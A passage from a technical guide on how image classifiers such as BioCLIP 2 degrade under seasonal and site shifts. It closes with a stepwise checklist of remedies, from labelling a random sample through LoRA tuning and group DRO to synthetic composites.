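Accuracy depends on the type of pre-training. Over all 546 sites, BioCLIP 2 averaged 84.3% and the general-purpose CLIP 72.3%. Accuracy also depends on the list of possible answers. At ten sites, BioCLIP 2's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 37.8% when the list grew from the local species to all 1,096 classes in the benchmark. Tuning with the improved recipe limited that fall to seven points, from 83.7% to 76.7%.

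Rastikerdar and Guan compared five networks from one family and found that larger ones performed better in new places and at new times, but fine-tuning still improved all five.

Careless tuning also does more harm to a pre-trained model, which has more accuracy to lose. On eight long StreamTrap records, a model without tuning averaged 76.2% on later images. Tuning on the first quarter of each record and then stopping lowered this to 73.1%, while stopping after three quarters gave 82.7%. The first quarter may have covered only one season. These averages come from different test periods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests collecting labels from a full year before relying on a tuned model.

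Users also cannot reliably tell from the model's confidence whether it will do well at a new site. Jeon and colleagues found a moderate correlation between confidence and accuracy, with many exceptions.

### Choosing a remedy

The steps below are for someone who can label at least a few new photographs, and they are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The options for someone who can't do this come after them.

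1. Label about 100 random photographs from many days of the new season, and test both the current classifier and an untuned pre-trained model on them. If either is accurate enough, use it and change nothing.
2. If both fall short, retrain the last layer on a balanced set, with perhaps 20 photographs of each combination of label cue and suspected shortcut. Check the result on the random sample. If it barely improves, the features probably lack the right cue.
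3. In that case, label a few hundred photographs of the kinds with the highest importance weights and retrain more of the network. For a pre-trained model, use a restrained method such as LoRA and correct for unequal class sizes.
4. If no new labels are available but the old set has overlap, use the old labels differently. When the shortcut is known, sample the groups equally or use group DRO, with strong regularisation in either case. When it is unknown, use importance weights, provided that the effective sample size is large enough.
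5. If there is no overlap because the season hasn't arrived, paste people or animals with every label onto backgrounds from an earlier year. Replace these images with real ones as soon as possible.
6. Use unlabelled adaptation mainly for changes in image quality, such as fog or sensor noise. With misleading scenery it can strengthen the shortcut.

If there are no new labels, no overlap and no believable artificial images, the data can't distinguish the snow rule from the skis rule. The safest course is then to send snowy photographs to a person until some of them have labels.
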